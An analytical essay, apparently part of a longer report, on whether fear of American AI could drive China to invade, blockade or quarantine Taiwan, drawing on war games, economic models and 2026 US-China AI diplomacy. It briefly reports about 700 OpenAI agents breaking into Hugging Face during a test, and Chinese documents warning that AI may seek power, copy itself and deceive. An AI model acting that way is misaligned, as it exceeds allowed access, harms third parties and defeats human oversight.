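In a military war game, teams command each side's forces, and the organisers' rules determine the losses that result. The best-known public game about Taiwan is CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023. It simulated a Chinese landing set in 2026 and was run 24 times under different assumptions. The designers used past landings, such as those in Normandy and on Okinawa, to estimate how quickly China could get troops ashore.

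In most runs, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the invasion. Chinese missiles wrecked US air bases in Japan and as far away as Guam, and sank two American aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 destroyers and cruisers, the Taipei Times reported. The United States lost about 3,200 troops in three weeks, according to Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023). But China lost most of its landing force before it held much of the island, and it failed to capture Taipei.

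The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, got a similar result that month in a war game with about 30 players, including retired Japanese officers. In two weeks of simulated fighting, China lost 156 warships, two of them aircraft carriers, and failed to take Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

Both results depend heavily on the United States fighting for Taiwan. In the CSIS run where Taiwan fought alone, China won. Beijing therefore can't infer from the games how likely an invasion is to fail. A Chinese leader who thought there was an even chance of the United States staying out could reasonably think an invasion had a roughly even chance of success.

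Washington would also have to act fast. According to the South China Morning Post, CSIS warned that there could be no "Ukraine model", in which the United States sends weapons but not troops. Ukraine gets its supplies over land borders, but China could surround Taiwan once a war began. The United States might also have little warning. Bloomberg Economics (2026) notes that China could hide its preparations or disguise their purpose, and that it already has thousands of missiles within range.

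In the CSIS game, American forces used up their long-range anti-ship missiles in about the first week. These missiles let aircraft attack the invasion fleet without flying into China's air defences, so a larger stock would make an invasion harder.

The United States also needs its bases in Japan. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships and force could be a "survival-threatening situation". A 2015 law lets Japan fight alongside an ally in such a situation, even if nobody has attacked Japan. China responded by discouraging travel to Japan and blocking imports of Japanese seafood. Chinese planners now have more reason to expect Japanese involvement, though Takaichi didn't promise to fight.

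CSIS thinks a failed invasion might destabilise Communist Party rule, which could be worse for Xi than losing the fleet. Protecting that rule from American AI would be one of his reasons for invading.

### Nuclear escalation

CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later added nuclear weapons to the invasion game and ran it 15 times. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) reports that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten the Party's rule. American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to keep Chinese teams from gambling on a nuclear strike.

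The danger could be greater if fear of AI caused the war. Chinese leaders who invaded because they thought American AI would end their rule might see little reason to accept defeat, since they would expect to lose power anyway. American diplomats would then have to offer reassurance about AI as well as Taiwan.

In January 2026 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, an exercise set in 2030, three weeks into a major war over the island. The paper concludes that such a war would create strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, particularly on the American-led side. It also finds that the United States and China could keep the exchange from becoming an all-out nuclear war.

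The organisers designed the exercise to introduce nuclear escalation, so it can't show how likely escalation is. They also concluded that the United States has too few precision missiles and too few smaller nuclear weapons. The finding that a nuclear war could stay limited comes from one exercise, and Chinese leaders would be unwise to rely on it.

Even a small chance of nuclear war could outweigh all the other losses. If Beijing considered such a war five times as bad as American domination, a loss of 500, an 8 per cent chance of it would account for the entire expected loss of 40 in the earlier examples, before counting any lost ships or exports.

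### Blockade

A blockade looks safer for China than an invasion because its troops don't have to land. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham 2025) describes 26 war games, set in 2028, that CSIS ran to test this. China's options ranged from coast guard boardings to attacks on American ships and bases in Japan. Responses ranged from a cautious Taiwan acting alone to American strikes on the Chinese mainland.

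The organisers fixed how far each side could escalate in 21 games and let the players choose in five, according to CSIS (2025). The games ran for up to 20 weeks, and for each week the rules determined which merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan and how much electricity the island could produce from their cargo.

Energy was Taiwan's main weakness. If no ships got through, the island would run out of coal by week nine and have only about 20 per cent of its normal electricity, enough for emergency services. Food would not be a problem even after 26 weeks. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) adds that a Taiwan with larger stocks and better preparations would still have about 80 per cent of its electricity in week eight. A greener energy system, with more natural gas and less coal and nuclear power, would be down to 20 per cent by then.

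In one game, China attacked ships off the coast while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys through Japanese waters. Electricity fell to 35 per cent of its peacetime level, but supplies had recovered by the end of the 20 weeks. The United States and Taiwan lost more than 100 merchant ships, and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. When China bombarded the power grid itself, Taiwan had much more trouble maintaining its electricity supply.

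Players who could choose whether to escalate were mostly reluctant to, but they often made small moves as signals, and their opponents responded with their own. Navies fired on each other in all five of these games, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). Some teams still found a way to limit the violence. CSIS recommends planning in advance how Beijing could de-escalate, so that Chinese leaders don't think further escalation is their only choice.

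The American side did better when Taiwan had strengthened its power grid, many merchant ships were available and US forces were more aggressive. More cargo got through and China's losses rose sharply, but the aggression also made a wider war more likely.

These games tested whether a blockade could force Taiwan to give in. A blockade meant to slow American AI would have an easier aim, because China would only need to keep chips from leaving, and a blackout would help. Some blockades that failed in the games could therefore count as successes for a leader worried about AI. But the delay would last only as long as the blockade, and in the convoy game American and Taiwanese forces had reopened supply lines within five months.

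### Pressure short of war

Beijing could also try to wear Taiwan down without a war. *From Coercion to Capitulation* (2024), by the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, two Washington think tanks, describes how this might work over about four years. China would combine harassment at sea and in the air, cyberattacks, sabotage and propaganda. It would aim to persuade people in Taiwan that their government couldn't protect them and the United States wouldn't, so that a new government would eventually accept a political settlement.

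The study describes a possible Chinese plan but doesn't test it against opponents who fight back. If the plan worked, Beijing might gain influence over TSMC with its factories and staff intact, which an invasion couldn't guarantee. But the plan would take four years, which is too slow for a leader who thinks the AI race will end in two, and American companies would probably keep getting the chips in the meantime.

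China could pressure Taiwan faster by restricting its energy imports. Taiwan imports about 98 per cent of its energy and generates almost half its electricity from liquefied natural gas, according to *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a tough policy towards China. According to Fox News, an "energy quarantine" could halve the island's power within weeks, forcing its leaders to choose between supplying hospitals and supplying chipmakers.

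A CSIS study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) concludes that a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan would cause serious problems but would not be enough to force major concessions or unification.

A quarantine does have a legal advantage, though. At the launch of the blockade study, Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained that international law treats a blockade, but not a quarantine, as an act of war. Beijing could justify its inspections by claiming a breach of Chinese law, for example on chip exports. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities added that Washington would struggle to build a coalition, because most countries could send their ships a little further out to sea.

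### What the economic models estimate

Bloomberg Economics published the most detailed public estimates in January 2024 and February 2026. They measure the first-year fall in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. The models combine the loss of Taiwan's chips, trade barriers and a financial market shock.

| Scenario | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
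| War involving the United States, 2024 estimate | 10.2% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 40% |
| War involving the United States, 2026 estimate | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% |
| Year-long blockade, 2024 estimate | 5% | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Year-long blockade, 2026 estimate | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |

The 2024 figures come from The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, a reprint of the Bloomberg study. The world loses about $10.6 trillion in the 2026 war scenario.

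In that scenario, the United States and China stop trading completely, and American allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods. Factories outside China that make advanced electronics cut production by 75 per cent because they can't get chips. In the blockade scenario, US–China tariffs are 50 per cent, allied tariffs are 25 per cent, and advanced electronics production falls by 60 per cent.

China's expected loss from a war fell by about a third between the 2024 and 2026 versions, while the American loss hardly changed. Much of the fall probably comes from Bloomberg Economics' new assumption in 2026 that China would stop exporting its own older chips and use them at home, leaving its factories short of only 30 per cent of the chips they needed. The 2024 study doesn't mention this assumption. It also used older trade data and a different trade model, so the fall doesn't mean that China's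 actual exposure shrank by a third in two years.

The confidential industry study gives higher losses. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned it from the consultancy McKinsey in 2022 to estimate the effects of losing Taiwan's chips. McKinsey estimated that economic output would fall by 11 per cent (about $2.5 trillion) in the United States and 16 per cent (about $2.8 trillion) in China. Mickle revealed these figures in the *New York Times* in February 2026, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

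Mickle doesn't describe the study's model. Chip companies were seeking federal subsidies at the time and had a reason to stress the danger, although the report's secrecy makes it less likely that it was written for that purpose. The study's figure for the United States is well above Bloomberg's figure for a full war, even though it starts only from a loss of chips. The two studies probably make different assumptions about how far companies could find substitutes. Bloomberg assumes that output in chip-using industries falls in line with the chip supply. If those industries stopped entirely, its 2026 model would put the world's loss from a war above 15 per cent.

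In 2022 Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. This figure leaves out foreign responses and knock-on effects, so it isn't a forecast of lost GDP. Some of the activity at risk would also survive. CSIS's *Disruptions to Trade in the Taiwan Strait Would Severely Impact China's Economy* puts Chinese trade through the strait at $1.4 trillion in 2022, but many ships could sail around the other side of Taiwan using a little more fuel.

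The blockade estimates agree more closely on China than on Taiwan. Vision of Humanity reports a 7 per cent loss for China, close to Bloomberg's 8.9 per cent. But it reports a loss of nearly 40 per cent for Taiwan, three times Bloomberg's figure, and only 2.8 per cent for the world.

In every study that covers both countries, China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States would. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China's percentage loss is nearly three times as large. A Chinese leader who fears falling behind cares about relative strength, so a blockade would have to slow American AI enough to outweigh China's larger economic loss.

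The models also leave out a lot:

- Bloomberg counts only the first year and no nuclear weapons or attacks on either country's homeland. Its figures exclude the dead and the warships China would have to replace.
- It doesn't model a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals, which would hurt American industry.
- A crash in AI shares could make the American loss larger than the model suggests.
- Companies that left China during a crisis might never return.

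### Why a small crisis could still hurt China

*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Marshall Fund, uses two scenarios to examine how using force would affect China itself. In the first, China quarantines Taiwan for several weeks, American warships escort merchant ships to the island without incident, and both sides then back down. In the second, China invades and fails after months of fighting. The study assumes, rather than predicts, that China loses about 100,000 troops in the invasion.

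In the economic chapter, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium argue that China depends more on foreign customers than it did five years ago. Its property market has collapsed and its consumers are spending cautiously, so growth has to come from exports, which equal about 20 per cent of GDP. In a small crisis, Beijing would have to convince Taiwan that it might escalate, and foreign customers that trade would soon return to normal.

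The damage would probably rise suddenly once investors decided that war was likely. Tens of billions of dollars might leave China each week during intense fighting, though its central bank could probably cope. The longer other countries kept a limited crisis going without giving China what it wanted, the more pressure China would face to back down.

But Wright and Vest doubt that economic losses would stop a leadership that had already decided on a major war. This weakens the economic case against an attack motivated by AI. If Chinese leaders believed American AI would destroy their government, they might accept losing a tenth of their output. They would have to be convinced of the danger first, and the losses give them good reason to examine the evidence closely.

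### What happened in the Strait of Hormuz

The 2026 war with Iran is recent evidence of how shipping responds to an attack on a major route. About a fifth of the world's oil trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Israel began their strikes on 28 February, and Iran started to close the strait four days later, according to Mekay (2026), in *International trade*. Traffic fell from an average of about 77 ships a day in January to four by 3 March, Trans.info reports.

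Insurers played a large part in this. During the tanker war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, they charged much more but kept offering cover. In 2026 they raised prices or restricted cover so sharply that many ships could no longer sail commercially. One analyst quoted by The Washington Times (2026) says the withdrawal of insurance, rather than mines or a naval blockade, closed the strait. That probably understates Iran's role, because insurers were responding to the real danger that Labh (2026) describes in *The maritime chokepoints that could be worse than Hormuz*, which included mines across the strait and Iranian attacks on ships.

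China might stop most shipping to Taiwan by attacking or seizing a few vessels, but it might not be able to control how far the disruption spread. If insurers decided the whole area was a war zone, they could also withdraw cover from ships bound for Shanghai. China underwrites less than 15 per cent of the world's cargo shipping, so it would struggle to replace foreign insurers. The Chinese government could insure ships itself, but foreign owners might still keep their crews away.

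The German Marshall Fund's small crisis scenario looks optimistic in assuming that American warships could escort ships to Taiwan without incident. The US Navy told shipping companies that escorts through Hormuz were not possible "for now", according to Reuters reporting cited in Riviera's *Hormuz warning ripples across global shipping chokepoints*. China has a much stronger navy than Iran and would be fighting close to home.

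While the Strait of Hormuz was closed, Washington blockaded Iran's own shipping and later expanded the blockade into a wide embargo. It might do the same to China, which imports much of its oil by sea. Labh wrote in mid-June that the strait was still effectively closed, three and a half months after the war began. Bloomberg expects a blockade of Taiwan to last well under a year, but the Hormuz closure suggests that both sides can endure longer than outsiders expect.

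Taiwan differs from Hormuz in ways that matter for AI:

- Tankers have no other sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Ships can avoid the Taiwan Strait, but ships bound for Taiwan can't avoid Taiwan.
- Other producers and national reserves can replace some lost oil. Gargiulo (2026), in *A Strait Line?*, reports that oil prices had risen by about 40 per cent by 30 March. TSMC's most advanced chips have almost no substitutes.
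- Advanced chips are small and valuable, and most leave Taiwan by air. Closing the sea lanes would not stop them directly, though a fuel shortage could.
- Iran was already under heavy sanctions and at war when it closed the strait. China would be risking a huge export trade that it still had.

### Sanctions and China's preparations

The United States and its allies could also punish China through trade and finance. *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis*, by Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council, estimates that sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at risk, not counting China's foreign-exchange reserves. China's economy is about ten times the size of Russia's, and the sanctions would do so much damage outside China that governments would find them hard to adopt unless China invaded or a war began.

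A quarantine would therefore probably bring only limited sanctions, perhaps on companies linked to the PLA. Wright and Vest add that sanctions alone couldn't stop a blockade, because Taiwan would run out of energy long before China felt their full effect. Sanctions would mainly serve to deter Beijing by making it expect a large loss.

Wright and Vest expect a major war to bring nearly complete trade embargoes and sanctions on Chinese banks, probably including the central bank. Hong Kong would probably lose its role as a global financial centre. The world economy might split into a group around the United States, a smaller one around China, and countries trying to trade with both. The damage to China would depend on how many countries joined the embargo and whether the US Navy could enforce it.

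China has spent years preparing for economic pressure. It launched its own system for cross-border payments in yuan in 2015, and a 2021 law lets it punish companies that comply with foreign sanctions. It has bought gold and built up large stocks of oil and grain. Its reported holdings of US government bonds fell from about $1.3 trillion in 2013 to less than $800 billion in 2025. It can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and weapons makers need, and it has already tightened controls on them.

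These steps, such as stockpiling oil to keep factories running, make a war easier to survive, but they can't replace the foreign customers who buy what the factories make. They also don't prove that Beijing plans an attack, since any government that watched the West freeze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 would want to protect its own.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion compared

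Bloomberg also models a rise in tension in which China tries to gain more control over the waters and airspace around Taiwan. This is Bloomberg's closest scenario to a mild quarantine, so the table uses it as a rough guide to one. The invasion column assumes that the United States fights.

| | Quarantine | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in China's GDP in the first year | 0.6% if it stays mild | 8.9% | 11% |
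| Main risk of escalation | A clash with ships or planes that refuse inspection | Battles over convoys, then attacks on bases | Nuclear use if the landing fails |
| Effect on AI chips | Small unless China stops aircraft or fuel | Exports stop almost at once | Production probably stops within days |
| How quickly exports could resume | Almost at once | Weeks or months, if the fabs are intact | Probably years, if the fabs are damaged |

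A quarantine's expected loss is larger than 0.6 per cent of GDP because it might escalate. Suppose it had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a year-long blockade and a 5 per cent chance of becoming a war with the United States. The expected loss would then be about 2.8 per cent, more than four-fifths of it from the chance of escalation. If a blockade had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a war, its expected loss would be about 9.7 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and the totals leave out military losses and nuclear risk.

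By these figures, an invasion would damage China's economy only slightly more than a blockade, because the loss of chips and trade does most of the harm in both cases. The military risks differ more, since China could end a blockade and keep most of its fleet, while a failed landing could destroy the fleet and perhaps bring down the government.

Coast guard inspections of ships would be China's cheapest option, but they would also do the least to American AI, because processors could still travel by cargo plane. China could order planes to land for inspection, but forcing down one that refused would be much more dangerous than boarding a ship. It could instead stop gas shipments to Taiwan, which reportedly stores less than two weeks' supply. Taiwan's government might then ration power to homes to keep its chip factories running for as long as possible.

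A blockade would stop new chips from reaching American companies, but not immediately. Bloomberg expects chip inventories to run out within weeks, while the industry study estimated that many large American technology companies could last several months before their businesses broke down. China would therefore suffer much of the economic damage, and face the greatest danger of a clash, before the blockade had done much to slow American AI.

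## What Beijing has said and done

A Chinese leader would need firm beliefs about American AI to accept the harm a blockade would do to China. Since 2025, Chinese leaders have talked a great deal about AI's importance, but much less about when advanced AI will arrive or whether the first country to get it could dominate the rest.

### Xi and the Politburo

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials, holds occasional study sessions, and state media publish Xi's remarks. The session on 25 April 2025 was the first on AI since 2018. Xi stressed that China should achieve superiority in AI and improve its own chips and software, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. He also asked for new laws and better monitoring of AI's risks. Beijing Review's *Xi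 urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he wanted China to use its system for "mobilizing resources nationwide", a phrase that could describe anything from subsidies to a national project.

State media headlined the speech as a call for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications. The government has kept that focus. In August 2025 it launched "AI Plus", a policy to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and public services that aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Premier Li Qiang, who runs the government day to day, held his own study session in February 2026 and called for a "comprehensive push" on innovation, industry and application, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

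The Party used more urgent language in its guidelines for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, promising "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies. These include machine tools, scientific instruments and basic software as well as chips, so the plan seems intended to end China's dependence on foreign suppliers, which Beijing would want regardless of AGI.

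In January 2026 Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making" technology and compared it with the early internet, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026). Later that month he led a Politburo session on "future industries", which include nuclear fusion and quantum computing. About a quarter of this Politburo's study sessions have been about technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026). Trivium China describes Beijing as pursuing a long-term strategy.

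If Xi means what he says, he already expects AI to change the economy on a very large scale. He hasn't publicly said when this will happen, or that a country a few months behind would be at the winner's mercy. He also spent a Politburo session on fusion, which would be a little odd if he thought the next two years would decide everything, though governments do plan for more than one future at once.

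### The American models that worried Beijing

Chinese regulators have taken AGI more seriously than was suggested by several AI experts, who long insisted that China's government and companies weren't "AGI-pilled", meaning that they didn't take AGI seriously, as Thompson notes in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). In September 2024 China's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework that said AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to enikos.gr, summarising Reuters. The 2026 edition adds that AI is increasingly capable of deception, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*.

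Specialists wrote these documents, and Chinese ministries publish a lot of them. The reaction in 2026 to Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws in software automatically, came from higher up. Mint reports that Beijing responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, claimed in August that it had done so.

On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article calling AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He listed threats to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, and named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to China's networks. An American official said the article reflected what Xi's government thinks in private, according to the L.A. Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026). The official is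 anonymous and works for the rival government, but the remark is one of the few public clues to private opinion in Beijing.

Chen's article is the closest statement on record to the fear in the forecasts, because he connected American AI with the survival of the Party. But he was writing about models that already existed and what a foreign enemy could do with them. A blockade of Taiwan would not affect Mythos, which runs on chips already in American data centres. The remedies for the problem Chen described are to fix Chinese software and build models that can find the flaws first, and Beijing asked its companies to do that.

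China's official media and foreign ministry reacted with hostility to American calls to slow AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the *Global Times*, a Party tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering.

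Amodei proposed a slowdown, but he also wanted Washington to keep its chip controls and other measures that hold China back. A Chinese official could be very worried about superintelligence and still reject a proposal that seemed designed to leave China behind for good, so a rejection doesn't show that Beijing is unafraid of an American breakthrough.

Two months later, on 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what humans expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest statement on the subject from such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) by jacquesthibs, a writer on LessWrong. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion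 rather than new policy.

*Qiushi*'s warning makes it harder to claim that the Party has never considered superintelligence. We can't infer much from it about Taiwan, because it was about AI that nobody controls. Someone with that worry has a reason to cooperate with Washington on safety. They might also want to stop a reckless American company by force, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, but no Chinese official has publicly drawn that conclusion.

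### What the Chinese labs are saying

Chinese companies now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In *AI 2027*, this process is what makes a short lead dangerous. Chow reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in recursive self-improvement in June 2026. In July Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would concentrate on self-improving AI for the next two years, an effort he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised to spend billions of dollars on safety, including research into how AI makes decisions.

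Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they expect AI that can do most human work, including AI research, but don't expect it to far surpass humans soon afterwards. Such a belief would justify spending a lot but taking very little risk of war, since China could reach AGI several months after the United States and still be in roughly the same position.

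Many of the people building China's AI seem less excited than their bosses. Some engineers at the top Chinese labs told the *Wall Street Journal* that an existential threat looked distant because the technology was still so new. Qian, the researcher who studied Washington's attitude to the American lead, told the *Journal* that people in American labs may see more dangerous things because their models are further ahead. If so, Chinese opinion could change quite quickly as Chinese models improve, even without new arguments or a decision by the Party.

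### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval. They add that neither country has as much secrecy and control over technology as both superpowers had in the nuclear arms race, and that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls doesn't look like racing. They suspect that American technology companies gain from exaggerating the Chinese threat, much as other industries exaggerated foreign threats in the past.

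Chinese behaviour up to 2025 fits this account well. Companies published their model weights, the government promoted applications, and some research money went to alternatives to large language models, such as "brain-inspired" AI, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing, says the government treats AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile" than to a god in a box.

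But some of the evidence has changed since the spring of 2026. Tse himself says that jumps in capability, the automation of AI development and several alarming incidents have pushed AI up Beijing's list of priorities. The best-known incident was in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Beijing is watching such incidents closely. He also thinks Beijing has become more willing to discuss an agreement as China appears to fall behind.

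American officials have found evidence of Chinese-linked groups trying to steal or copy the best American models. The L.A. Times takes this as a sign that China wants similar capabilities, whatever its diplomats say. China surely does want them, but companies also routinely copy better products, and wanting what a rival has is a much weaker motive than expecting the rival to destroy you.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's description therefore seems right about a race to superintelligence but less accurate about the general competition, in which China is trying hard to keep up. China's leaders are more worried than they were in 2025, mainly about hacking and loss of control. Xi has said nothing in public that comes close to the near-certainty a preventive attack would require.

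Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change, because China may feel compelled to race if it hears often enough that a race is under way. President Trump added to this talk in September 2026, when he said that the United States was ahead by at least a year, maybe a year and a half, and that some people say two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most measurements at the time put the lead at four to nine months, so a Chinese analyst who believed him would have been more afraid than the evidence justified.

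### Responses that don't involve force

Beijing has responded to the American lead mainly by building up its own supply of chips. China has long been short of them. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that the country had limited computing power, and DeepSeek had to delay a model in 2025 because it didn't have enough. The state supports Chinese chipmakers, while AI companies have filled part of the gap with rented and smuggled chips. It is hard to know how far Beijing organises the smuggling, but the government has little reason to stop it.

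Chinese companies also save compute by learning from American models, and American firms accuse them of distillation. If the accusations are right, distillation is close to an ideal policy for a country in second place, since its rival pays for the expensive experiments. Its limit is that a company that only copies can't get ahead.

A less obvious response is to give models away. In July 2026 Xi encouraged other countries to use open-source AI and said its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Open models win foreign users who might otherwise depend on American companies, and they are cheap enough to attract Western businesses with large AI bills, as the Council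 on Foreign Relations notes.

Open weights also make sense only if Beijing doesn't expect a decisive moment soon, because a government that thought its best model was about to become a superweapon would not let Americans download it. What China publishes may therefore be a better guide to Chinese beliefs than speeches are. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have begun to keep their best work private. If so, they could have commercial reasons, but a government order to all of them at once would be a serious warning sign.

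China's most forceful response has been to restrict exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which it did in 2025 in reply to American tariffs. That autumn Trump and Xi made a one-year deal to roll back some of their trade and technology controls, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In September 2026 American negotiators were still trying to get rare earth shipments back to what they considered a normal level.

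Restricting rare earth exports gave Beijing a way to hurt American industry without military force, and it could tighten or ease the restrictions as talks went on. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think this leverage may shrink over time, presumably as other countries open mines and refineries. A hawk could then argue that Beijing's peaceful options are running out. For now, though, a leader who wanted to retaliate over chips could tighten export controls much further before he needed to use the navy.

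The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips, which targeted China's access to compute, was a small test of this. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi met Trump in Shenzhen as planned three days after the US Commerce Department issued the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi may yet retaliate, since the effects of the rule will take months to appear.

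### Talks with Washington

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | On AI | On other matters |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to begin talks on AI safety | Boards for trade and investment; a warning from Xi about conflict over Taiwan |
| Washington, September | A continuing dialogue; a channel for reporting AI incidents | Lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way; two more months of trade truce; a planned memorandum on military crises |
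| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that humans stay involved in military decisions | A statement by Trump that the United States doesn't support Taiwanese independence |

Progress was slow. A week before the September summit, the two governments seemed unlikely to hold even one AI session in time. China's commerce ministry then announced that the first dialogue had taken place as part of that month's trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The discussion therefore began among trade officials rather than in an arms control forum.

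The two governments also describe their agreements differently. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore does not prove that Xi now believes in superintelligence.

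The incident channel is for emergencies, such as an AI agent that breaks into the other country's computers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. By mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

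After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi would do "joint guardrails". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account, saying that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. He also said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's own record of the meeting is short and mentions only safety risks and human control.

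None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead shouldn't open up its technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks the American lead is still small enough for China to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But that belief also makes war less likely, because a country that expects to catch up has no need to attack.

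The talks are useful to Beijing mainly for avoiding accidents. They would help if an AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital and Xi's advisers had to work out whether an American had ordered it. They don't solve the commitment problem, since Washington has promised nothing about how it would use a large lead. Daniel Remler of CNAS doubts that Beijing sees uncontrolled AI as a problem to settle by treaty, especially while it thinks it is negotiating from a weaker position.

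American and Chinese military officers also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A government can hold such talks while preparing for war, so they are weak evidence about its intentions. They could still matter a good deal if a collision in the Taiwan Strait coincided with panic about AI.

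### Taiwan and 2027

According to Axios, two American officials did the most to make the 2027 date well known. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he thought China wanted to be able to take Taiwan within six years. In 2023 William Burns, then head of the CIA, spoke publicly about Xi's instruction to the PLA.

In their more reassuring public assessment for 2026, American intelligence agencies say that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. This doesn't contradict Burns, but it covers only an invasion, and China could organise a blockade with much less preparation.

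In April 2026, bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 at 20 per cent. That price is old, and it may have been too high even then. Betting against an unlikely event ties up money for a long time for a small return, so such prices can stay above the probability that most informed people believe is right.

Specialists have tended to take a quarantine or blockade of Taiwan more seriously than an invasion. In late 2023 CSIS and a Taiwanese defence institute surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts. Most in both groups thought China could carry out a quarantine or a blockade, but only about a quarter of the Americans, and fewer of the Taiwanese, thought it could carry out an invasion. The survey predates every AI model that has alarmed Beijing, so it can't show whether AI has changed anyone's mind.

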